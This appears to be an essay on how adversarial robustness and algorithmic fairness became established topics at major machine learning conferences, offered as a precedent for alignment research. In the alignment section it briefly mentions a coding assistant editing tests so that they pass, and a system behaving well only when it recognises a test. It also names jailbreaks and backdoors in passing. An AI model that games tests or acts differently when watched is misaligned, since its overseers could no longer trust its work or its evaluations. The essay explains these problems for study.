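# Adversarial Robustness and Fairness as Precedents for Alignment Research at Machine Learning Conferences

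## What does it mean for a research concern to enter the main tracks?

Researchers in adversarial robustness, algorithmic fairness and alignment study ways that machine learning models go wrong. Robustness researchers study inputs that someone has altered to fool a model. Fairness researchers study models whose decisions treat some groups of people worse than others, and alignment researchers study AI systems that pursue something other than what their developers and users intend. Robustness and fairness began as minority concerns and became ordinary subjects at the largest machine learning conferences. Alignment is now entering the same conferences, and the two older fields are the closest precedents for what may happen to it.

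The three most important annual machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers in most sciences publish their main results in journals, but machine learning researchers publish many of theirs in the proceedings of these conferences, so the people who select the papers have a large say in what counts as a contribution.

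### How the conferences select papers

The main track of a conference is its peer-reviewed programme of full papers, separate from its workshops and special tracks. NeurIPS, for example, has separate tracks for position papers (which argue for a view) and for evaluations and datasets. Its *Call For Papers 2026* prohibits submitting the same paper to more than one track.

NeurIPS, ICML, and ICLR each accept roughly a quarter of submissions. The NeurIPS figures below come from the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The ICML figures, which include position papers, come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). The number of ICLR submissions comes from ICLR (2026), and the number of acceptances from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

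| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2026 (both tracks) | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

The ICLR share makes the reviewers look harsher than they were, because authors withdrew about 5,000 of those papers before a decision. ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that received a decision.

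The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook describes the review process. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages. Anonymous reviewers rate it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair (a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers) recommends a decision. Senior area chairs each supervise about ten area chairs, and a few program chairs run the whole process. As far as possible, each area chair in 2026 handled papers from a single subject area.

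Most reviewers are also authors. ICML requires each submission to supply one qualified author as a reviewer, unless its authors have no one to offer. A young subject has few authors and therefore few expert reviewers. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs conceded that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". This disadvantage presumably shrinks once a subject grows past a certain size, because its own authors join the reviewing pool.

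Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same sample of papers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. One accepted paper on a new topic is therefore weak evidence that the field has taken the topic up, and several years of acceptances by many different reviewers are much stronger evidence.

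Workshops are smaller meetings on one theme, usually a day long, which researchers propose and run. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals. ICML asks that workshops lean more towards new ideas and open problems than the main conference does, and ICLR describes them as a way to bring people with common interests together "to form communities". Many workshops publish no proceedings, and both NeurIPS and ICML let authors submit work from such a workshop to the main track afterwards. A workshop is therefore a natural place to first present work on a concern that main-track reviewers do not yet know how to judge.

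Main-track acceptance carries more prestige than workshop acceptance. When the Munich Center for Machine Learning, a German research centre, announced its 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, MCML (2026) counted 94 main-track papers and 16 workshop papers separately. Academic employers and grant panels look at publication lists. Companies also recruit at the conferences, and NeurIPS lets registrants tell its sponsors that they are looking for a job. A publication record now also affects who may submit. For 2027, ICLR allows an author at most one paper on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer, a rule that, as Arbuzov and colleagues point out, mostly affects people who have never published at a major venue. The value of one acceptance in salary or grants is hard to measure, but a doctoral student with four or five years to build a record takes a real risk by choosing a subject that the main tracks seldom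 accept.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the idea back to spam filters, but most researchers think of image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck".

A computer stores each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. In the most common version of the problem, the attacker may raise or lower every one of these numbers by at most 8. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so the limit becomes 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. If *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct category and *f* the classifier, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

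*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every number *i* in the picture.

A person will normally still see a cat in the altered picture. But the change can mislead the classifier because the attacker can adjust all the picture's numbers at once, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Even a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers.

The limit of 8/255 is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows and may change. Biggio and Roli build theirs from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal might be to cause any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The attacker might know everything about the classifier, including the weights it learned in training (a "white-box" attack), or might only be able to send it pictures and read the answers. A defense that works under one threat model may fail under another.

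Once researchers have specified the threat model, they can measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and an attacker working within the 8/255 limit then gets it to mislabel 2,500 of those. Its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its measured robust accuracy is 70%. A better attack might succeed on another 1,000 pictures, which would lower the measured figure to 60%, so the true robust accuracy is at most 70%.

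### Group fairness

A group fairness criterion requires some statistic of a model's decisions to be equal across groups of people. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. Of these applicants, 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay.

Under the simplest criterion, demographic parity, the bank must approve the same share of each group. It could do this by approving 60 applicants from A and 60 from B, but it would then turn away at least 20 people in A who would have repaid and make at least 10 loans in B that will end in default.

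A different criterion, equal opportunity, requires the same approval rate in both groups among people who would repay. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. A bank with perfect foresight would approve only the 80 people in one group and the 50 in the other who would repay. It would satisfy equal opportunity, since every creditworthy applicant gets a loan, but violate demographic parity, since the approval rates are 80% and 50%. Which criterion is right depends on why the groups differ and on what the bank owes its applicants.

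### Alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists it as one of four safety problems, separate from robustness, and describes it as building models that represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values.

If a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a program until it passes its tests, and the assistant edits the tests instead, it has satisfied the literal instruction without doing what the programmer wanted. Robustness and fairness research offer little insight into this case, because no attacker tampered with the request and no group of people fared worse than another.

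The three subjects also differ in how easily a researcher can tell success from failure. In image tests of adversarial robustness, every picture comes with its correct category. A fairness researcher must choose a criterion and obtain records of decisions, outcomes and group membership, which can be hard to get, but the calculation is then short. An alignment researcher often has no correct answers to compare against, because someone must first say what the intended behavior was, and intentions are vague. Alignment also concerns how a system behaves where nobody is checking, which is hard to test because a system able to recognize a test might behave well only during the test.

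The borders between these research areas are not sharp. A prompt written to make a chatbot drop its safeguards is both an adversarial input and an alignment concern. Many authors also use "alignment" for any training on human ratings of a model's answers, even when the aim is only to make the answers more pleasing. A count of alignment papers can therefore vary severalfold with the definition.

### Leaderboards

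A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by their score on a fixed test. RobustBench, for instance, ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy.

Leaderboards appeal to reviewers because reviewers have little time and may not be specialists. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper review takes two hours. On the NeurIPS overall rating scale, "limited evaluation" is the standard example of a reason to reject a technically solid paper. A leaderboard removes much of the doubt about a paper's evaluation. If the best earlier method scored 70% and the new one scores 71%, the reviewer can quickly see that the paper improves on earlier work, without wondering whether the authors picked an easy test or a weak method for comparison.

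The same convenience works against papers without a number to report. A paper that poses a new problem has no existing ranking to enter, and a new approach to an old problem usually ranks near the bottom. NeurIPS reminds area chairs that new approaches cannot match the best existing results at first. In 2026 it also had authors label their papers by type of contribution, with options including "concept and feasibility" and "negative results", so that reviewers could apply different standards to them. These measures suggest that reviewers were not already giving such papers an equal chance.

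### Four signs of mainstream status

"Mainstream" is a loose word, but four things that outsiders can observe make it more definite.

One sign that a research concern has entered the main tracks is that its share of accepted papers holds up for several years, since a burst of interest can fade. The share matters more than the count because the conferences have grown fast. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS, and to 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. At a constant acceptance rate, a subject that doubled its accepted papers between 2020 and 2025 would have lost share. Measuring a share takes some work. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, used the titles and abstracts of 69,290 accepted main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025.

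A subject may also have its own area in the list that authors choose from when they submit a paper. At ICML, "trustworthy machine learning" covers fairness, robustness and safety, among other things. ICLR has an area for "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". The 2026 NeurIPS list does not name robustness, fairness or alignment, and its nearest entry is "socio-technical aspects of AI". A named area helps when organizers use it to match papers with knowledgeable reviewers, but it is a poor way to count papers on one subject. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists 535 papers in ICLR's societal area for 2024, and that total does not show how many dealt with fairness and how many with privacy.

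Shared benchmarks are the third sign. When most papers on a subject report results on the same few tests, researchers have at least agreed on a version of the problem, even if no one maintains a leaderboard.

The last is agreement on what evidence a paper must present before reviewers believe its claims. In robustness, reviewers came to expect an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defense under test. Such rules can emerge long after benchmarks do, and researchers may all use the same test for years while disagreeing about what a good score proves.

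A subject can meet all four conditions while the problem that gave rise to it stays unsolved, because the conditions describe what researchers do and agree on, and researchers can agree and still be wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues give the same caution about the NeurIPS experiments, which measured only how much reviewers agree. A subject's share of papers can rise because of funding or fashion. A benchmark has to simplify, and it may leave out the part that matters. Hendrycks and colleagues made this point about small changes to images, noting that someone who writes malware has no reason to keep it nearly identical to a harmless program as long as it evades the detector. A classifier with excellent robust accuracy at 8/255 might give no protection against that person.

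The bank illustrates the same gap. Suppose it selects 60 applicants from group A carefully enough that all of them repay, and picks 60 from group B by lottery. A researcher who judged the bank only on demographic parity would give it a perfect score, because it satisfies that criterion exactly. But on average 30 of its group B borrowers will default and be left with debts and damaged credit records.

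## How did adversarial examples become a main-track subject?

Researchers had been finding ways to fool machine learning systems, starting with spam filters, for about ten years before the subject became popular at the main conferences.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described how spammers defeated filters by adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. They modeled the contest as a game. The filter adds up the evidence from each feature of an email and marks it as spam if the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and leaves the email alone if those changes would cost more than getting through is worth. Dalvi and colleagues calculated the spammer's best strategy and designed a filter to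 counter it, which did much better than an ordinary filter in their experiments. They assumed that the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon dropped this assumption and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to get past it.

Both papers appeared at KDD, a data mining conference. In 2007, NeurIPS hosted a workshop, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, whose organizers hoped to draw its community's attention to security problems. The workshop led to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, introduced by Laskov and Lippmann (2010). Security researchers also had AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Occasionally a paper got into a main track. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a lecture on the state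 of the field, cites one from ICML 2006.

In the early 2010s, many researchers suspected that only simple, linear classifiers were easy to fool. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov built in 2013 using a nonlinear classifier. Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past the detector, and they guessed that the classifier's complexity protected it.

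Later in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, showed in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that the guess was wrong. They used the gradient of the classifier's score, which gives the direction of change in the input's features that changes the score fastest. Their program altered a malicious file step by step in the direction that made it look most harmless to the classifier, while staying within a fixed distance of the original. The method evaded the PDF detectors easily, and they also demonstrated it on images of handwritten digits. It works on any classifier whose score varies smoothly, including neural networks.

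Biggio and Roli complain that later papers treat 2014 as the year the field began, and that newcomers then spent years rediscovering what security researchers already knew. The neglected work includes their own, but the dates support their complaint. Goodfellow, who worked on the rival discovery, agrees that Biggio's paper came out first, though he also has a 2012 email that mentions the rival project. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) repeats the error of dating the beginning of the research to 2014. That year is a reasonable starting date only for deep learning researchers' interest in the subject.

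### The discovery in deep networks

The 2014 date comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posted that December and presented at ICLR the following year. According to Biggio and Roli, the group was trying to understand what deep networks (neural networks with many layers) had learned about images. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network put a picture in a different category, and expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the pictures looked the same.

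For a picture *x* and a wrong category *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* such that

*f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every number in the altered picture still between 0 and 1.

They found such a change for every picture they tried on every network. In one illustration, AlexNet, whose success in 2012 had started the deep learning boom, labeled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich".

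Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial changes did. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made to fool one network often fools another. Among six classifiers trained to recognize digits, examples made for one caused error rates from 2% to 87% on the others. Some examples even fooled networks trained on entirely different images. Transfer makes the security problem more serious because an attacker can build a substitute model and use it to develop adversarial examples.

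### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow, since it ran a general-purpose optimization routine many times over for each picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is, and θ is the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* has one entry for each number in the picture. An entry is positive if raising that number would increase the loss and negative if lowering it would. The attacker keeps only the signs and moves every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training repeats millions of times, so anyone able to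 train a network could also attack one.

The idea came from a theory by Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave enough like linear classifiers that many small input changes can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. Changing one input by 8/255 moves the total by only about 0.003. Changing every input by that amount, each in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, moves the total by about 9.6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

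On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, the method was tested with an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network that normally made under 2% errors misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The paper's best-known picture shows a panda that a leading image classifier labels a gibbon after an invisible change.

The theory has held up less well than the attack. A ReLU network, a common type of neural network, divides possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each one, so the theory predicts that a picture and its adversarial version will usually share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they usually do not, and that the adversarial direction crosses more regions than a random one. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers kept using the attack anyway.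 The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a ready-made function for it in CleverHans, a free software library.

The fast attack also made a defense practical. In adversarial training, researchers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this, but their attack was too slow for large experiments. With the faster one, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78% with a larger network, which equaled the best published result for that version of the task. A reviewer with no interest in security could still value the paper for improving accuracy.

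### The 2017 competition

Defenses multiplied, but their inventors usually tested them against attacks they had chosen themselves. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, tried to address this with a competition for NIPS 2017 in which independent teams attacked each other's defenses. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues describe the event in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). They also give a longer-term reason for the work: similar weaknesses might one day let attackers take control of very powerful AI systems, so they consider robustness an important part of AI safety.

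The competition had one track for defenses and two for attacks, one for causing any wrong answer and the other for causing a specific wrong answer. The final round drew 107 defenses and 156 attacks. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, limiting the change to each pixel to between 4/255 and 16/255, and then ran every defense on all the altered images. Kaggle, a website for data science contests, hosted the leaderboard.

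The contest organizers ranked defenses by average accuracy over all the attacks. The winning defense, from a team at Tsinghua University, scored 95.3%, but it classified only 11.8% of the images correctly against the attack that damaged it most. The defense with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, came 24th in the official ranking. A real attacker would choose the attack that works, so the official ranking rewarded the wrong quality. The organizers calculated the worst-case scores after the contest and published them alongside the ranking.

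### Adversarial training as an optimization problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which ICLR accepted for 2018, gave the field a formal objective that covered both attack and defense:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *S* is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as all those within the 8/255 limit.
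- The inner "max" is the attacker's problem, to find the allowed change δ that makes the classifier's loss on the picture as large as possible.
- E is the average of this worst-case loss over pictures *x* and their correct categories *y*.
- The outer "min" is the defender's problem, to choose weights θ that make the average as small as possible.

If the defender could reduce the worst-case loss close to zero for every picture, no allowed attack would succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Earlier defenses had offered no such guarantee. The formulation also linked the subject to robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that Mądry and colleagues trace to Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

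Nobody knows how to solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the researchers approximated it with an attack called projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a random point within the limit and takes several small fast-gradient-sign steps. If a step would take a number past the limit, the attack sets that number to the limit instead. During training, the program runs this attack on each batch and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

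The approach depends on the attack coming close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses were all very similar. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They acknowledged that this was not a proof, because a much more damaging change could still exist that gradient-based attacks would not find.

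On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, their network classified 45.8% of the test pictures correctly under their strongest attack with a limit of 8/255. Robust training reduced its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a similar network trained normally. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, accuracy under attack was 89.3%. They released the code and invited other researchers to break both networks. Goodfellow reported the next year that the MNIST network had withstood several months of public attacks under its own threat model, but that attackers could defeat it by changing the pictures in other ways.

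In July 2018, ICML gave a best-paper award to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which they broke most of the defenses they examined from that year's ICLR. The selectors treated exposing weak evidence as a major contribution in its own right. By then the subject clearly belonged in the main tracks, since ICLR had accepted enough defenses for ICML to honor a paper about their failures.

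### Growth in numbers

Most counts of papers on the subject use arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work, often before peer review. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in the two years before their 2017 survey. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini put the total at over 1,000 in a reading guide (Carlini 2018) that he last updated in November 2019. He also kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement from Waseda University in Japan. He included any paper he judged to be mainly about adversarial examples, regardless of quality.

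A group at Waseda University has continued the list automatically. They trained a simple classifier on Carlini's entries to recognize similar papers by their wording, and they include every new paper that scores at least 40%. This added 2,806 papers between September 15, 2025 and September 1, 2026, or about eight a day.

The two totals should not be added and treated as a single measurement. In the group's tests, the classifier almost always scored a paper from Carlini's list higher than one from outside it, but those tests used older papers. The 2026 entries include many on jailbreaks (prompts that make a chatbot drop its safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviors that an attacker plants during training). One entry, with a score of 71%, is about detecting AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. The continuation therefore covers a wider area of AI security than the image attacks of 2014.

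The counts include papers that no conference accepted, so they also don't show how much of the main tracks the subject occupies. But growth from about 75 papers a year to several thousand is far too large for changes in definition to explain.

The field got its own conference in February 2023, when the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in Raleigh, North Carolina. SaTML covers attacks, defenses, and related subjects such as privacy. It began more than four years after the ICML award, so it could not have contributed to the subject's rise. It gives specialists a place to publish and meet now that the general conferences have grown so large.

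### Why did the subject catch on?

People have attributed the subject's rise to a striking demonstration, small datasets, a single clear metric, a link to theory, and the prominence of the early authors. The two discoveries of 2013 allow a rough test of these explanations. Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues both used gradients to fool neural networks, stated the attack as an optimization problem, and worked with handwritten digits. The features the two papers shared cannot explain why deep learning researchers came to treat the Szegedy paper, rather than the Biggio paper, as the origin of the field.

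This is evidence against the idea that small datasets started the field, although they probably helped it grow. A student could run experiments on MNIST or CIFAR-10 without a large computing budget, and most of the landmark papers used one or both.

The link to theory is an even weaker explanation. Dalvi and colleagues published a formal game in 2004, with a theorem about its equilibrium, but few papers on the subject appeared at the main conferences afterward. Mądry and colleagues published their objective in 2017, when interest was already rising fast. It gave researchers a common way to state the problem, and it may have reassured reviewers who wanted more than another attack or patch.

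The striking demonstration is better supported as an explanation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, attributes the wide interest of vision researchers to Szegedy and colleagues' results, and Biggio and Roli say much the same despite their complaint about credit. Anyone can look at two photographs that look identical and see that the computer has made an absurd mistake, whereas it is hard to show in a picture that a PDF file has evaded a malware detector.

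Goodfellow adds that before 2013, image classifiers made so many errors on ordinary pictures that one more would not have been surprising. Once they began to match people on some benchmarks, it seemed absurd that they could fail on a picture any child could recognize, and the failure needed explaining. This account fits the timing well, but it is one participant's recollection.

The effect of having prominent authors is hard to separate from the effect of the demonstration, because the same early papers had both. Szegedy's co-authors worked at Google, Facebook and two universities, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to create AlexNet. Goodfellow co-wrote the 2013 paper and the paper on the fast gradient sign method, and helped to organize the 2017 competition. Their standing must have won the early papers some readers. Measuring how many would require a similar demonstration from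 an unknown group, and there isn't one.

A clear metric probably did the most to sustain interest in adversarial examples, though it came too late to start it. Szegedy and colleagues reported how large a change they needed to fool a model, and researchers later settled on measuring accuracy against changes within a fixed limit. Anyone could then propose a defense and compare its score with earlier ones. Goodfellow called this setup the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He thought it drew so much attention because it was simple to state and extremely hard for the defender to win.

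He also thought it was a poor model of real attacks, but had hoped that a defense good enough to win it would work more generally. By 2018 he was disappointed, because the best defenses were those researchers had trained directly on the metric, and they failed against changes the metric did not cover.

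## How did algorithmic fairness become a main-track subject?

Algorithmic fairness reached the main tracks at about the same time as adversarial robustness, but much of the early interest in it came from government officials and journalists. Fairness researchers also founded their own conference in 2018, five years before SaTML first met.

### From a theory paper to a workshop

Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, date the beginning of the field to about 2009 and say that it grew slowly at first. One of its founding papers is *Fairness Through Awareness*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues presented at a theoretical computer science conference in 2012. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, summarize its principle as treating similar people similarly. Demographic parity and equalized odds compare whole groups,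 whereas Dwork and colleagues compared individuals. For every two people *x* and *y*, they required that

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Here *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each possible decision about person *x*, *D* measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and *d* measures how much the two people differ for the purpose at hand. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart by a bank's measure, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. The hard part is choosing *d*, because someone has to decide which differences between people should count. Dolata and colleagues point out that the principle leaves this open.

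Few people outside theoretical computer science noticed this work. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil left her job in 2011 to study the harm algorithms could do. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, a 2014 post on her blog, mathbabe, she recalled that as far as she knew, nobody else had been paying attention to such questions, though Dwork's group was already working on them.

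O'Neil was reporting on a one-day workshop at NIPS in Montreal, which she described as crowded. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, had organized the workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML), for December 12, 2014. The abstract on the NeurIPS website includes the questions of how a classifier can stay accurate without discriminating and which formal fairness properties are meaningful. Machine learning researchers could work on either question within their own field.

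The abstract also cites a White House report from a 90-day review of big data that President Obama ordered at the start of 2014. The reviewers warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. They recommended more "technical expertise to stop discrimination", and the workshop's organizers wrote that they were taking up this call. Hardt had already been working on fairness for years, but with the report the organizers could present the subject to NIPS as a matter of public importance that needed its attendees' skills.

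### The COMPAS investigation

In May 2016, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. American courts use such risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Julia Angwin and her colleagues compared the scores of defendants in one Florida county with their later arrest records. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

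Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) recount that later analysts objected to some of ProPublica's methods and found the scores equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants. If scores are calibrated, then, for example, about 70% of people given a 70% chance of reoffending do reoffend.

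The story seems to have changed what researchers chose to study. Lenders and Oloo, who classified 1,570 papers from computer science and law, found a notable rise in work on criminal risk assessment in the years that followed. They saw a similar rise in work on hiring after 2018, when the public learned that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that favored men. The timing alone doesn't show that the news caused either rise. Most fairness papers remained general, though the share about a particular domain, such as health or criminal justice, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023.

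### Why no score could satisfy both sides

ProPublica and its critics were both right about the numbers because they measured different things. Suppose a program scores 100 defendants from each of two groups, giving each person a score of either 70% or 20%. The groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
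| High scorers (70%) who reoffend | 42 of 60 | 14 of 20 |
| Low scorers (20%) who reoffend | 8 of 40 | 16 of 80 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high score as those in group B.

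Suppose the designers now try to give group B the same error rates as group A. They would have to give high scores to 36% of its 70 non-reoffenders, or about 25 people, and to 84% of its 30 reoffenders, also about 25. Only half of the high scorers in group B would then reoffend, compared with 70% in group A. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. In 2016 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this conflict arises for any imperfect yes-or-no prediction when base rates differ.

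Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that can take any value. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, the share of people with a given score who reoffend equals that score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

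The proof needs only a little algebra. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *a* the average score of its non-reoffenders and *b* the average score of its reoffenders. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal its base rate, so

(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* = *p*.

The two balance conditions require *a* and *b* to be the same in both groups. For the groups in the table, this gives 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.5 and 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* = 0.3. The only solution is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the program must give every non-reoffender a score of 0% and every reoffender 100%. Any other pair of unequal base rates leads to the same solution. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. With equal base rates, the program can satisfy all three by giving everyone the same score, though this would be useless to a judge.

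Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a program can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. The same is true of a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

### Why a theorem helped

Reviewers at a technical conference can check a proof even if they feel unqualified to judge whether a court has treated defendants justly. Kleinberg and colleagues made the reviewers' job easier by not recommending any definition of fairness. Their work also left problems for other researchers to solve, such as finding the best compromise between two criteria or the most accurate score that satisfies one of them. At NIPS 2017, two of the three researchers and several new colleagues published a follow-up, *On Fairness and Calibration*, which showed that a calibrated score can in general equalize only one type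 of error across groups.

Mathematics alone had not started a rush of papers when Dwork and colleagues published their theorems in 2012, or when Dalvi and colleagues published their spam game in 2004. The impossibility results of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Chouldechova probably owed much of their influence to explaining a dispute that was already in the news. Neither result first appeared in the main track of a machine learning conference. Kleinberg and colleagues presented theirs at the theory conference where Dwork and colleagues had presented, and Chouldechova published hers in a journal.

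### Fairness in the main tracks

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, accepted at NIPS 2016, Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro defined equalized odds and showed how to achieve it by adjusting a trained model's decisions. Submissions were due in May, the month of ProPublica's story, so the story is very unlikely to have prompted the paper, though it may well have helped the paper find readers. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) mapped the citations around the field's main conference and found that Hardt, Price and Srebro's paper was the most cited in the cluster on fairness and machine learning.

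In 2018, when ICML gave a best-paper award to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, it gave another to Lydia Liu and colleagues, including Hardt, for *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. The paper questioned the field's own criteria by asking what happens to people after a fair decision. In its model, a borrower's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. A bank that lends more to a disadvantaged group to satisfy demographic parity may give loans to people who are likely to default, and the group's average score can fall as a result. Liu and colleagues showed that equal opportunity can also cause this kind of harm in some circumstances.

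Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counts papers on fairness and bias at NeurIPS. It found two in 2015 and four in 2016, including workshop papers. The numbers then rose quickly:

| Year | Main track | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 24 |
| 2018 | 16 | 109 |
| 2019 | 36 | 78 |
| 2020 | 36 | 113 |
| 2021 | 50 | 118 |
| 2022 | 71 | 310 |

Most of the early growth in fairness research was at workshops. The number of fairness papers in the main track doubled between 2019 and 2022, but the track grew from about 1,400 papers to about 2,700, so their share stayed at roughly 2.5%.

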